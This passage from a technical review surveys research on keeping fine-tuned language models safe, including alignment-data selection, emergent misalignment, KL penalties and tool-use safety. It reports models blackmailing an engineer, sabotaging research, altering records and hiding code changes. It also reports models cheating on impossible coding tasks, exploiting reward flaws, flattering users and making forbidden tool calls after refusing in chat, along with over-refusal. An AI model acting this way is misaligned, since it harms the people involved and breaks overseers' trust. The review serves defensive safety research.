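To find out, they had to align models themselves, so they trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples, which paired questions from BeaverTails with answers by Llama-2-7b-Chat. For each safety example, they took the hidden state at the last token of the answer and calculated its cosine similarity to the hidden state of every task example. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They averaged these values for each safety example, then built separate alignment sets from the 1,000 or 5,000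 examples with the highest averages, the same number with the lowest, and the same number chosen at random.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model aligned on the 5,000 most similar examples gave harmful responses to 44.7% of the 300 harmful test requests, compared with 41.3% for the random set and 39.7% for the least similar set. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, the rates were 39.0%, 36.7% and 35.7%. The 3.3-point difference between the most and least similar sets on SAMSum is only ten answers.

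The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size in any one test. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-2-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and with two harmful task datasets as well as the two harmless ones. Without further defences, the least similar set did better than the most similar set in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on 100 openly harmful examples.

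Some of the larger gaps are partly due to differences before fine-tuning. The headline figure of 10.33 points matches the result for Llama-2-13B on SAMSum, where the rates were 80.3% and 70.0%. But models aligned on similar examples already averaged 16.7% before fine-tuning, compared with 10.3% for the others, so they were less safe to begin with. Initial differences can't explain every gap, since Gemma-2-2B models aligned on 1,000 examples started within two points of each other and ended 20 points apart on SAMSum.

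The amount of alignment data also mattered. Llama-2-7B aligned on all 7,774 examples had a harmful response rate of 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower than with any of the selected sets. A company that has the full set would do better to use all of it than to discard the part that resembles a customer's task.

The clinic can't act on these results directly, because someone else has already aligned its model. It could use them to choose between two chat models if their makers published the alignment data. Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples during fine-tuning in some runs, and the advantage of the dissimilar alignment set remained. On Alpaca, the rates for Llama-2-7B were 27.7% and 17.3%. But they added the same kind of examples every time, so these runs don't show whether the added examples should resemble the task.

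Similarity to the task data could be harmful in the original alignment data and helpful in the fine-tuning mix, plausibly because of when the model sees the safety examples. When alignment comes first, later training on similar inputs can overwrite it, and nothing in the task data restores it. When the model sees safety and task examples together, a refusal that resembles the task data helps it learn to tell task inputs from requests it should refuse. Theorem 2 also gives a reason to include dissimilar examples in the mix, since a proxy without context overlap does not reduce task performance, but it does not show that such examples protect safety.

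An experiment in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety examples sometimes protect very little. Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 harmless examples in which keeping or sharing data is good advice, such as retaining research data so others can check the results. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. A judge found 11.9 to 31.2% of their answers on privacy unacceptable, up from 0.2 to 2.4% before fine-tuning.

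Adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the task data four to one. Adding 50 good answers to questions about users' privacy brought the rate back to roughly where it had started. These 50 examples came from the same generated set as the test questions, which probably makes the result look better than it should. Still, the useful examples were close to the task data, since in the original models the hidden states for privacy questions were almost as similar to those for research questions as the hidden states for research questions were to each other.

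### Examples that correct the model's present failures

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed SPF) select safety examples according to how the model already responds. Before building their method, they tested the idea on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They gave each model harmful requests from Aegis and sorted them into easy ones, which the model refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. They then replaced every target answer with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned the models on either the easy or the hard requests.

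The hard requests led to lower harmful response rates in all three models. Every example used the same refusal as its answer, so the difference must come from the requests. However, a single fixed refusal is a brittle way to teach safety.

The DataRx method replaces the division into easy and hard with a continuous score. It starts with 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 paired with compliant answers, taken from 20 categories of harm. For each pair, it records the model's hidden state in every layer at the token marking the end of the answer. It then averages these vectors within each group to get a refusal centre Cᵣˡ and a compliance centre C꜀ˡ for each layer l.

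Let hˡ(x, y) be the hidden state for request x and answer y in layer l. The refusal score in that layer is

sˡ(x, y) = cos(hˡ(x, y), Cᵣˡ) − cos(hˡ(x, y), C꜀ˡ)

where cos is cosine similarity. The score is positive if the answer lies closer to the refusal centre and negative if it lies closer to the compliance centre. DataRx averages the scores over all L layers:

R(x, y) = (1/L) Σ sˡ(x, y)

Averaging avoids having to find the best layer for each model, which earlier research had found to vary.

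The model then writes its own answer to every request in the safety dataset. If y_ref is the answer in the dataset and y_own is the model's answer, the example's final score is the gap

R(x, y_ref) − R(x, y_own)

DataRx ranks the examples by this gap and takes the highest-ranked ones that fit the budget. One highly ranked example asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The dataset's answer is a refusal that scores 0.140 and the model's own answer scores −0.100, so the gap is 0.240. An example near the bottom asks how to slip an insect into someone's food. The dataset's answer offers suggestions (−0.108) while the model refuses (0.164), so the gap is −0.271, and training on the example would make the model less safe.

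### How much does the ranking add?

When Zhang and colleagues mixed in random examples from Aegis, BeaverTails and RedOrca, the same dataset could improve safety for one combination of model and task and reduce it for another. They then compared several ways of choosing examples from Aegis and BeaverTails, always adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives harmful response rates averaged over the seven tasks, which included mathematics, medical questions, translation and code.

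| Safety examples added | Llama 3, BeaverTails | Llama 3, Aegis | Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5, Aegis | Mistral, BeaverTails | Mistral, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 20.24% | 19.06% | 19.06% | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Random | 59.23% | 7.50% | 50.08% | 13.77% | 88.31% | 37.77% |
| Rewritten by Paraphrase | 20.46% | 6.07% | 17.69% | 9.59% | 72.59% | 30.14% |
| Refusals spread over topics | 27.89% | 6.04% | 22.65% | 5.65% | 71.72% | 32.90% |
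| DataRx | 13.70% | 4.31% | 12.29% | 4.64% | 62.43% | 29.96% |

In the headline result, for Llama 3 with BeaverTails, the rate fell from 59.23% with random examples to 13.70% with DataRx. This comparison overstates DataRx's effect, because adding random BeaverTails examples was far worse than adding none. DataRx lowered the rate by 6.5 points compared with fine-tuning on the task data alone. Elsewhere, the paper reports 17.19% for the same setting, which would reduce the improvement to about three points.

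Much of the reduction also comes from choosing refusals. DataRx selects only from harmful requests paired with refusals, whereas a random draw can include answers that comply. Selecting refusals spread evenly over topics, without looking at the model's own answers, lowered the rate from 59.23% to 27.89%, about two thirds of the total reduction. Choosing the longest answers, which are rarely plain refusals, raised the rate for Llama 3 to 53.74% even with Aegis.

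The remaining third, from 27.89% to 13.70%, is better evidence that the model's own failures matter. Zhang and colleagues also compared ranking by the full gap with ranking by R(x, y_ref) alone, which picks the strongest refusals. With 100 examples from BeaverTails, the harmful response rate of Llama 3 was 6.74% with the strongest refusals and 3.22% with the largest gaps. For Mistral, the rates were 45.36% and 40.22%. Using the gap helped moderately in every case they tried.

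The choice of dataset often mattered more than the method of selecting examples from it. Random examples from Aegis protected Llama 3 and Mistral much better than the best examples DataRx found in BeaverTails. A clinic with limited time would therefore do better to look for a dataset with good answers before ranking examples, though it can do both. When Zhang and colleagues applied DataRx to data generated by GR-SAP, which already rewrites the model's unsafe answers as refusals, the rate for Llama 3 was 3.40%, compared with 11.99% for random selection.

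*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a similar reduction in examples for reasoning models. Training on 700 examples that its method selected from a pool of 40,000 made the models about as safe as training on the whole pool. When a language model judge selected the examples, 5,616 were needed for a similar result.

The comparison with Paraphrase does not show whether format or failure matters more. DataRx had the lower average rate for all three models with both datasets, but Paraphrase did better on several tasks. With BeaverTails and Llama 3, for example, Paraphrase's rate on sentence completion was 9.95%, compared with 13.57% for DataRx. Some of Paraphrase's success with BeaverTails may not come from format, because the Llama-2 model that did the rewriting could have replaced bad answers with refusals. With Aegis, where random examples were already useful, rewriting lowered the rate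 for Llama 3 by only 1.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues also dispute Eiras and colleagues' conclusion that honest customers are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. Eiras and colleagues had fine-tuned Llama-2 on seven ordinary task datasets, and its harmful response rate was 0% on one test and slightly below its starting level on the other. Zhang and colleagues found that a learning rate ten times as high damaged safety much more, and that Mistral became considerably less safe even at the lower rate. The higher rate usually gave better accuracy on the task, so an honest customer has a reason to choose it.

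### What the refusal score leaves out

The strength of a refusal is itself a stand-in for safety. The score R measures whether the model's internal state resembles refusal, not whether the model should refuse. Some answers that DataRx ranks as failures are quite cautious. Llama 3's answer about Mount Rushmore begins by warning that defacing the monument is illegal, although Zhang and colleagues report that it goes on to make harmful suggestions. In another highly ranked example, which scores −0.088, the model's answer begins by advising against insulting people's appearance.

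The parent's question about a sedative shows how this can go wrong for the clinic. If the model gives the right amount and a helpline number, its answer probably lies near the compliance centre, because it supplies the requested information. If the public dataset answers the question with a refusal, the gap between the two answers is large and DataRx ranks the example near the top. The method would then select an over-refusal example because the model handles the question well. Limiting the pool to harmful requests helps only if the dataset labels the parent's question as harmless.

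This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found when they varied the number of safety examples in a mathematics fine-tune. Lower harmful response rates generally came with more refusals of harmless questions. Adding more Aegis examples sometimes raised the harmful response rate, which they attribute to overfitting on the risks that the selected examples cover.

DataRx also gives a low rank to requests that the model handles well before fine-tuning but badly afterward, because it ranks requests using the model's answers from before fine-tuning. Bakman and colleagues' privacy questions are an example. Their models gave unacceptable answers to at most 2.4% of these questions before fine-tuning, so a ranking based on those answers would have left out nearly all the examples that turned out to be needed.

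### A budget of 100 examples

Suppose the clinic also wants a model that calculates doses. Its task data are 7,000 word problems with worked solutions, and it can add 100 safety examples from a public pool. The table shows four requests from the pool, each paired with a refusal. The refusal gaps and the similarities to the task data are invented for illustration.

| Request | Model's present answer | Similarity | Refusal gap | Criteria that favour it |
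|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a cruel poem about my sister-in-law. | Refuses | 0.15 | −0.01 | Difference |
| Write an appeal for a charity that doesn't exist. | Writes it, with a warning | 0.20 | 0.21 | Difference, present failure |
| Ten forged prescriptions yield 30 tablets each. How many tablets is that? | Refuses | 0.80 | 0.01 | Format |
| How much paracetamol can a 20 kg child take in a day? | Gives the correct dose | 0.85 | 0.26 | Format, present failure |

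The poem is the weakest candidate. The model already refuses it, and the only argument for it comes from Hsiung and colleagues' work on earlier alignment, which does not apply here. The charity appeal is a better choice because the model actually fails on it. The clinic could also use Paraphrase to turn the appeal into a word problem about the donations, so that the model is trained on a refusal in the format of its task.

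The criteria differ most on the request about forged prescriptions. DataRx would leave it out because the model refuses it now. But the clinic is about to train the model on 7,000 problems in which the right response to a list of quantities is to calculate, and the model may stop refusing after that. Choosing safety examples that match the format of those problems would include the request.

Selecting examples by format or by present failure would favour the question about paracetamol, but the clinic should first replace the refusal with the correct dose and a warning not to exceed it. DataRx would then drop the example because its refusal gap would be close to zero, although the clinic needs some examples like it to limit over-refusal.

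Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 7,168 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with room for about 72 safety examples at their ratio. The harmful response rate was 31.0% with no safety examples. When the safety examples came from BeaverTails, the rate was 67.7% with random examples, 22.7% with Paraphrase and 18.7% with DataRx. With Aegis, the corresponding rates were 5.4%, 4.1% and 0.9%. Accuracy on the problems ranged from 65.8%, with random BeaverTails examples, to 67.3%.

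The clinic could choose examples by both format and failure. It would fine-tune a trial copy of the model on the word problems alone, then give this copy every request in the pool, both in its original wording and as a word problem. Staff would check the answers that look worst. The 100 examples would come from the confirmed failures, spread over different topics, plus some harmless questions that the trial copy wrongly refuses. The clinic would add these to the task data and fine-tune the original model on both. This would catch the forged prescriptions if the trial copy had learned to count the tablets. It requires an extra training run and would find only the failures that requests in the pool trigger. Neither Eiras and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this combination.

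## Does safety learned from the dataset carry over to situations it does not cover?

The clinic's 100 safety examples can cover only a few of the requests its model will receive. The combined loss doesn't determine the model's answers to the rest, which depend on how the model generalises. Learning to refuse forged prescriptions could also make the model more careful with diagnoses, but bad behaviour generalises too.

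### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained insecure code without any warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

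The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so a clinic has reason to worry about plausible errors in its notes. However, unlike a clinic's notes, these datasets consisted entirely of wrong answers.

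A model can also learn to misbehave only in the field it was trained on, but training favours misbehaviour across fields. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* measured the general solution as more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. A proxy alignment dataset therefore has to counteract a strong tendency for misbehaviour to spread beyond the field of the training data.

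### A deliberately limited proxy

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety learned from a small proxy dataset carries over to other situations. They kept the proxy below a quarter of the training data and chose examples that did not properly cover the situations where they measured alignment.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as the proxy for safety. The aim was for the model to learn the bad advice but still behave well on unrelated questions. This set-up is artificial, but it makes it easy to see whether misbehaviour spreads. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and any score below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored lower. This standard is strict, so some of the misaligned answers may be only slightly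 worse than the original model's.

Mixing the 300 examples into the medical data slightly lowered general alignment. Giving the examples more weight raised it, but the model learned less of the medical task. The best trade-offs between the task and alignment came from a KL penalty on the same examples, which holds the model's predictions close to those of the original model, and from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, also used a KL penalty and found no significant drift towards harmful personality traits after fine-tuning on harmless data.

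The KL penalty used the same prompts as mixing, so missing coverage can't fully explain why mixing failed. Even 300 prompts barely related to the test questions can protect the model's behaviour on those questions if the training targets are suitable.

The other experiment concerned sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at these problems and at calculating remainders, which the dataset never mentions. It also confirmed more false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, with the largest increase in mathematics. The researchers counted a confirmation as sycophantic only if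 the model gave the right answer when asked directly, which excluded errors caused by ignorance.

The proxy in this experiment was a set of conversations in which the assistant corrects a false claim about a capital city. A KL penalty on these conversations looked promising, as did a penalty on changes to the model's hidden states. Removing the part of each task update that lies along the alignment gradient, an idea similar to SPF, gave the best trade-off. But the results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

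### Goodhart's law or poor examples?

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the failure of mixing to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In their view, the model fits the proxy examples without learning the wider behaviour they represent.

This reading fits only part of their evidence. The strong form of Goodhart's law is that optimizing a proxy harder eventually makes the real goal worse. In the medical experiment, however, giving the proxy more weight improved general alignment and harmed the task. The strong form better describes Fang and colleagues' results with generated data, where the harmful response rate rose when safety examples made up too much of the mix.

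The comments on the post suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the problem lay in the example answers. One reader asked where the answers came from and how helpful, honest and harmless examples could make a model less aligned at all. If the original model had written the answers, training on them would have worked much like a KL penalty, and the large difference between the two methods would be surprising. Azarbal and colleagues replied that the answers came from a preference dataset, not the original model, and that some of the preferred answers were good only in comparison with the rejected ones. They agreed that it would be valuable to repeat the experiment with answers sampled from the original model. The reader also asked what happens if a model trains on the proxy alone, since any misalignment would then have to come from the examples. The reply gives no result for this test.

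The concession weakens the Goodhart reading of the medical experiment, because a model that generalises faithfully from mediocre answers also becomes less aligned. DPO's success weakens it too, because DPO trains a model only on which of two answers is better, so it can use a pair in which neither is good. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing with a more varied safety dataset, although either its variety or the quality of its answers could explain the improvement.

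Preliminary results in *some generalizations of emergent misalignment* help separate the effects of the examples' two faults, unfamiliar wording and poor answers. Training models on their own regenerated answers improved alignment and coherence, while training them on other models' answers made them less coherent but no less aligned. If this holds for Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar wording alone would not have lowered its alignment, so the poor answers are the more likely cause.

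Another reader objected to an example that Azarbal and colleagues used to motivate the work. One of them had found that a model fine-tuned on seemingly harmless "risky" economic decisions came to prefer conspiracy media. The reader pointed out that the dataset covered risk-taking in general and rewarded choices that go against conventional wisdom, so a preference for contrarian media was unsurprising. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the two experiments.

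### How close the proxy has to be

In the sycophancy experiment, correcting false claims about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming such claims, but corrections on more distant topics did not. Azarbal and colleagues describe the link between how close the topic is and how well the corrections protect as anecdotal, and they built a toy task to examine it under controlled conditions.

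In the toy task, a Gemma model learned to name one of three colours, depending on the position of a point and on a trigger word. The words belonged to seven categories, including foods, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. After the initial training, the model was always right, even for new points and new words. Azarbal and colleagues then changed the correct colours and fine-tuned the model on nine words for positive emotions, each with 20 points. They wanted the colours to change for this category only, but accuracy on all the others fell to zero. Random guessing would have been right about a third of the time, so the model was probably using the new colours everywhere rather than just forgetting the old ones.

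They then added 20 points with the original colours for a single word from another category. In most categories, the model learned the right colours for that word but still got other words in the same category wrong. This is better evidence than the medical experiment that a model can fit the proxy without learning the wider behaviour, because every proxy answer was correct. With five words from one category, accuracy also rose in categories that the proxy did not include.

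Azarbal and colleagues attribute this improvement to the larger number of words. But each word came with 20 proxy examples, so going from one word to five also raised the number of examples from 20 to 100 and the mixing ratio from 0.10 to 0.36. A run with one word and 100 examples would show how much of the improvement comes from having more words.

The results also depended on how close the proxy was to the task data. Negative emotions, the category most like positive emotions, were the hardest to protect. Accuracy on them rose slowly as Azarbal and colleagues added more examples of them, and the gains rarely spread to other categories. In contrast, a single random string restored much of the lost accuracy on other random strings. This may be because random strings are less like the task data, but they had also had different colours from the other categories from the start, which could have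 made them easier to keep separate.

A proxy therefore seems to work best when it resembles the behaviour it should protect, and that behaviour seems easiest to protect when it is unlike the fine-tuning task. The clinic's model might keep refusing to help with burglary after seeing a few examples, because burglary has little in common with medical notes. A stranger's question about Anna Berg's diagnosis is much more like the notes, so preserving the refusal may take more examples specifically about medical privacy. Bakman and colleagues' results on privacy fit this pattern.

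### Safe in one context and unsafe in another

Mixing worked much better for Dubiński and colleagues, at least on ordinary questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with GPT-4.1's answers to everyday requests. Even when code made up 90% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. They then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the code examples. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

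Code and everyday conversation look very different, which probably makes it easy for a model to learn separate behaviour for each. But a model can also learn separate behaviour for examples that differ only in content. In another experiment, all the training examples were recipes, and the 20% about fish contained a poisonous ingredient. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

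The clinic could run into the same problem if some of its notes include other patients' details by mistake. A model trained on those notes together with refusals might protect privacy in conversation but still reveal such details when it writes a note.

Safety carried over better when good examples came after the bad ones than when the two were mixed. OpenAI reports that small amounts of further fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment, even with data unrelated to the original bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues partly confirm this. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Afterwards, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when a formatting instruction made the prompts look like code. This was about ten times the rate without the instruction, but far below the 22.3% for the model trained on a mix. A likely reason is that training on a mix keeps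 rewarding insecure code in its own context, while training on the later conversations does not. The comparison is not exact, because the amounts of data also differed.

### From health to other subjects

The small models in Azarbal and colleagues' experiments transferred little of what they learned from one topic to another, but a much larger experiment at OpenAI found broad transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They compared the result with a model trained only on standard data for the same amount of computing time.

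In one version, all the added conversations were about health. The model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. Fourteen of these improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. On a test of whether models cheat when a coding problem is impossible, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. Another version left out all conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on health tests.

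The added conversations covered a narrow topic, but their lessons apply more widely. Jagadeesh and colleagues designed them so that being generally helpful or simply refusing would not be enough. A conversation about withdrawing from a medicine might require the model to admit uncertainty and avoid an irreversible step, and both habits are useful in coding too. The clinic's 100 safety examples are mostly refusals and teach much less. The experiment had no run in which the 5% consisted of plain refusals, so we can't tell how much the richer conversations add. Some of the tests are internal to OpenAI, which makes the result harder for others to check.

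After training on conversations from many subjects, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. One of the tests that improved measures deception in tool use, although Jagadeesh and colleagues had not specifically trained the model to behave well with tools.

### From chat to tool use

Many models can now act through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software. The clinic might give its model a tool for opening patient records. Refusing a request in chat does little to protect a patient if the model opens the record anyway.

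*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched versions of harmful requests. In one version, the model could only write text. In another, it also had tools, including one that retrieves patient records. Fixed rules classed a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or lacked a required approval. The table shows how often each model refused in chat, and how often it made an unsafe tool call on the requests it had refused.

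| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal, all system prompts | Neutral system prompt | System prompt with safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289. Command R has the lowest rate mainly because it rarely uses tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

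The gap may be partly due to wording, because the tool version not only makes tools available but also names specific ones in its prompts. The rules also flagged 1.4 to 3.4% of harmless runs, but that is too few to explain the larger gaps.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a more direct contradiction in six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some runs, a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final answer. This happened in 219 runs, fewer than one in twenty, even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. The count may be somewhat too high because software blocked forbidden calls in a third of the experiment, so a model could try a call, see it fail and only then refuse.

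Both teams tested finished models, whose training data are mostly unpublished, so their results can't show that a lack of tool examples caused the gap. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this from Anthropic's own models. They studied fictional dilemmas in which a model with tools can reach its goal by unethical means. In one such test, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of runs. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 had used chats without tools.

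To see whether such training could be enough, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version on a smaller model. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, misalignment in the dilemmas fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Anthropic then added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of its chat exercises without changing the users' requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster. Since the tools and the system prompts changed together, the test doesn't show which of them helped.

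### Explained reasons and sample refusals

But Kutasov and colleagues also found that safety learned from chat examples can transfer to tool use. In their "difficult advice" dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with no tools and no dilemma of its own. They compared this dataset with examples that closely resembled the test, using Claude Sonnet 4 and averaging over three kinds of misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

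| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, ordinary good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, answers that discuss values | about 30 million | 3% |
| Test-like dilemmas, answers that discuss values | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice in chat | 3 million | about 1% |

The chat format alone therefore can't explain why Claude 4's safety training carried over so poorly. The earlier chats mostly contained harmful requests from users, which teach a model when to refuse but little about how to pursue its own task honestly. The advice dataset directly addresses the honest pursuit of a task, even though someone other than the model faces the dilemma.

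The two smaller sets of test-like dilemmas offer the closest comparison between sample refusals and explained reasons. The assistant avoids the unethical act in every example of both sets. For one set, Kutasov and colleagues generated the answers with an added instruction to think carefully about the model's role and to respect rules and human decisions, then removed the instruction before training. These answers discussed the model's values more often, and training on them reduced misalignment to 3%, compared with 15% for the other set. The difference remained when they compared a selection of the datasets at exactly 8,000 examples each.

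They conclude that reasons matter more than actions. This is plausible, but the instruction may also have changed what the assistant did. For example, an assistant told to be transparent might report a problem to a manager, while the ordinary one keeps working. To isolate the effect of the reasons, they could have deleted the explanations from the better answers and trained on the actions alone.

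Not every kind of explanation is enough, either. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrites each answer to match Anthropic's written principles. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misalignment was 19%. The answers before rewriting already came from a model told to follow those principles, so they probably contained some reasoning too.

Training on dilemmas that resembled the test carried over less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, but a more controlled comparison used versions of Sonnet 4. The version trained on difficult advice scored best overall on a broader automated test of misaligned behaviour, ahead of those trained on dilemmas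 resembling the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also taught principles through documents instead of conversations. They trained a model on texts about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, models trained on such documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

Document training can also backfire. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to give a model a belief meant to stop misalignment from spreading when the model learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards. The misalignment spread more than it did without the documents, and one test found some misalignment even before reinforcement learning began. These documents had a different purpose from those about Claude's principles, so the two results do not contradict each other. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim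 that their methods would prevent a model from learning to exploit rewards.

Their tests also cover only a few kinds of misconduct. In later simulations of other workplaces, Anthropic found agents that altered records, hid a change to code or mislabelled a transcript.

The clinic could add reasons to its own examples. When a stranger asks about Anna Berg, the refusal could explain that a diagnosis belongs to the patient and that the model can't tell who is asking. The same reasons would apply to opening her record with a tool. But 100 answers of 300 tokens each total 30,000 tokens, a hundredth of the advice dataset, and Kutasov and colleagues report no results for a dataset that small.

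## Does a safety-aligned reference model protect better than a dataset?

The clinic's 100 safety answers contain just one token at each position, while its safety-aligned reference model assigns a probability to every possible next token after any text.

Researchers take three kinds of information from a reference model. Many use its output probabilities and penalise the new model's KL divergence from them. Others use its weights and limit how far, or in which direction, training may move the new model's weights from them. A third group uses its internal representations. Asif and Amiri, for example, keep the directions linked to refusal fixed.

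### Probabilities instead of labels

Suppose the reference model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "I" with 0.3 and "Sure" with 0.1. In this simplified case, "Sorry" and "I" lead to refusals and "Sure" leads to compliance. A proxy alignment dataset contains one answer to the request, which begins with "Sorry".

A network computes a raw score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of token v is

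q(v) − t(v)

where q is the new model's probability and t is the target. With cross-entropy on the label, t is 1 for "Sorry" and 0 for the other tokens. At the start of fine-tuning, the three gradients are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so training raises "Sorry" at the expense of the others and would continue until its probability reached 1. A KL penalty with the reference model first has the same gradient, but its targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. All three gradients start at zero and stay there until the task data move the model. The penalty then pulls it back to the old distribution, including the 10% chance of compliance.

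The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters if the fine-tuned model becomes safer than the reference model. Suppose the fine-tuned model never says "Sure" and divides the probability between "Sorry" and "I" in the same proportion as the reference model. The penalty is infinite if the reference model comes first, but only 0.11 if the fine-tuned model does. Putting the reference model first therefore pushes the fine-tuned model to keep everything the reference model did, including bad behavior that the other order would let it drop with little penalty.

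The literature uses both orders. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) put the reference model first. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) puts the fine-tuned model first, as does the notation in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025).

### The penalty still needs prompts

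With the reference model P_ref first, the penalty is

E[KL(P_ref(·|x)‖P(·|x))]

where E is an average over some set of prompts x. The developer has to choose this set. Yi and colleagues use safety prompts, while the other three papers compute the penalty on the task data.

A reference model replaces the dataset's answers, but the clinic still has to choose the prompts. If it compares the two models on its medical notes, they may agree perfectly on every note and still differ on a stranger's question about Anna Berg. If it uses its 100 safety prompts, the comparison has the same gaps in coverage as before.

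The penalty also needs the beginnings of answers, because it compares the models' predictions one token at a time. At the twentieth token of an answer, both models are given the first 19. If those 19 tokens already comply with a harmful request, the reference model may well continue to comply, and the penalty then trains the new model to do the same.

Still, the same prompts can be much more useful when paired with reference answers. In their medical experiment, Azarbal and colleagues got better trade-offs from a KL penalty than from mixing the same examples into the training data. SafeGrad gives a clearer comparison.

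### Removing conflicting updates

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for providers whose customers may slip harmful examples into their task data. At each step, they compute the gradient g_task of the task loss and the gradient g_safe of the KL penalty on safety prompts. If the dot product of the two is negative, following the task gradient would make the penalty worse. They then replace g_task with

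g′_task = g_task − [(g_task · g_safe)/‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

This vector is at right angles to g_safe, so a small step along it leaves the penalty almost unchanged. The full update adds ρ g_safe, where the weight ρ is normally 1. Zhang and colleagues' method, SPF, also removes the conflicting part of the task update but computes its safety gradient from a single labelled refusal.

The main test used Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples. Most asked the model to classify the sentiment of a short text, and between 5 and 25% were harmful. The defences could use 100 safety examples. With 5% harmful data, the harmful response rate was 3.3% with SafeGrad and 3.1% with plain mixing. With 25%, the rates were 4.2% and 37.5%, respectively. The harmful examples, safety examples and test questions all came from versions of BeaverTails, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds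 of request.

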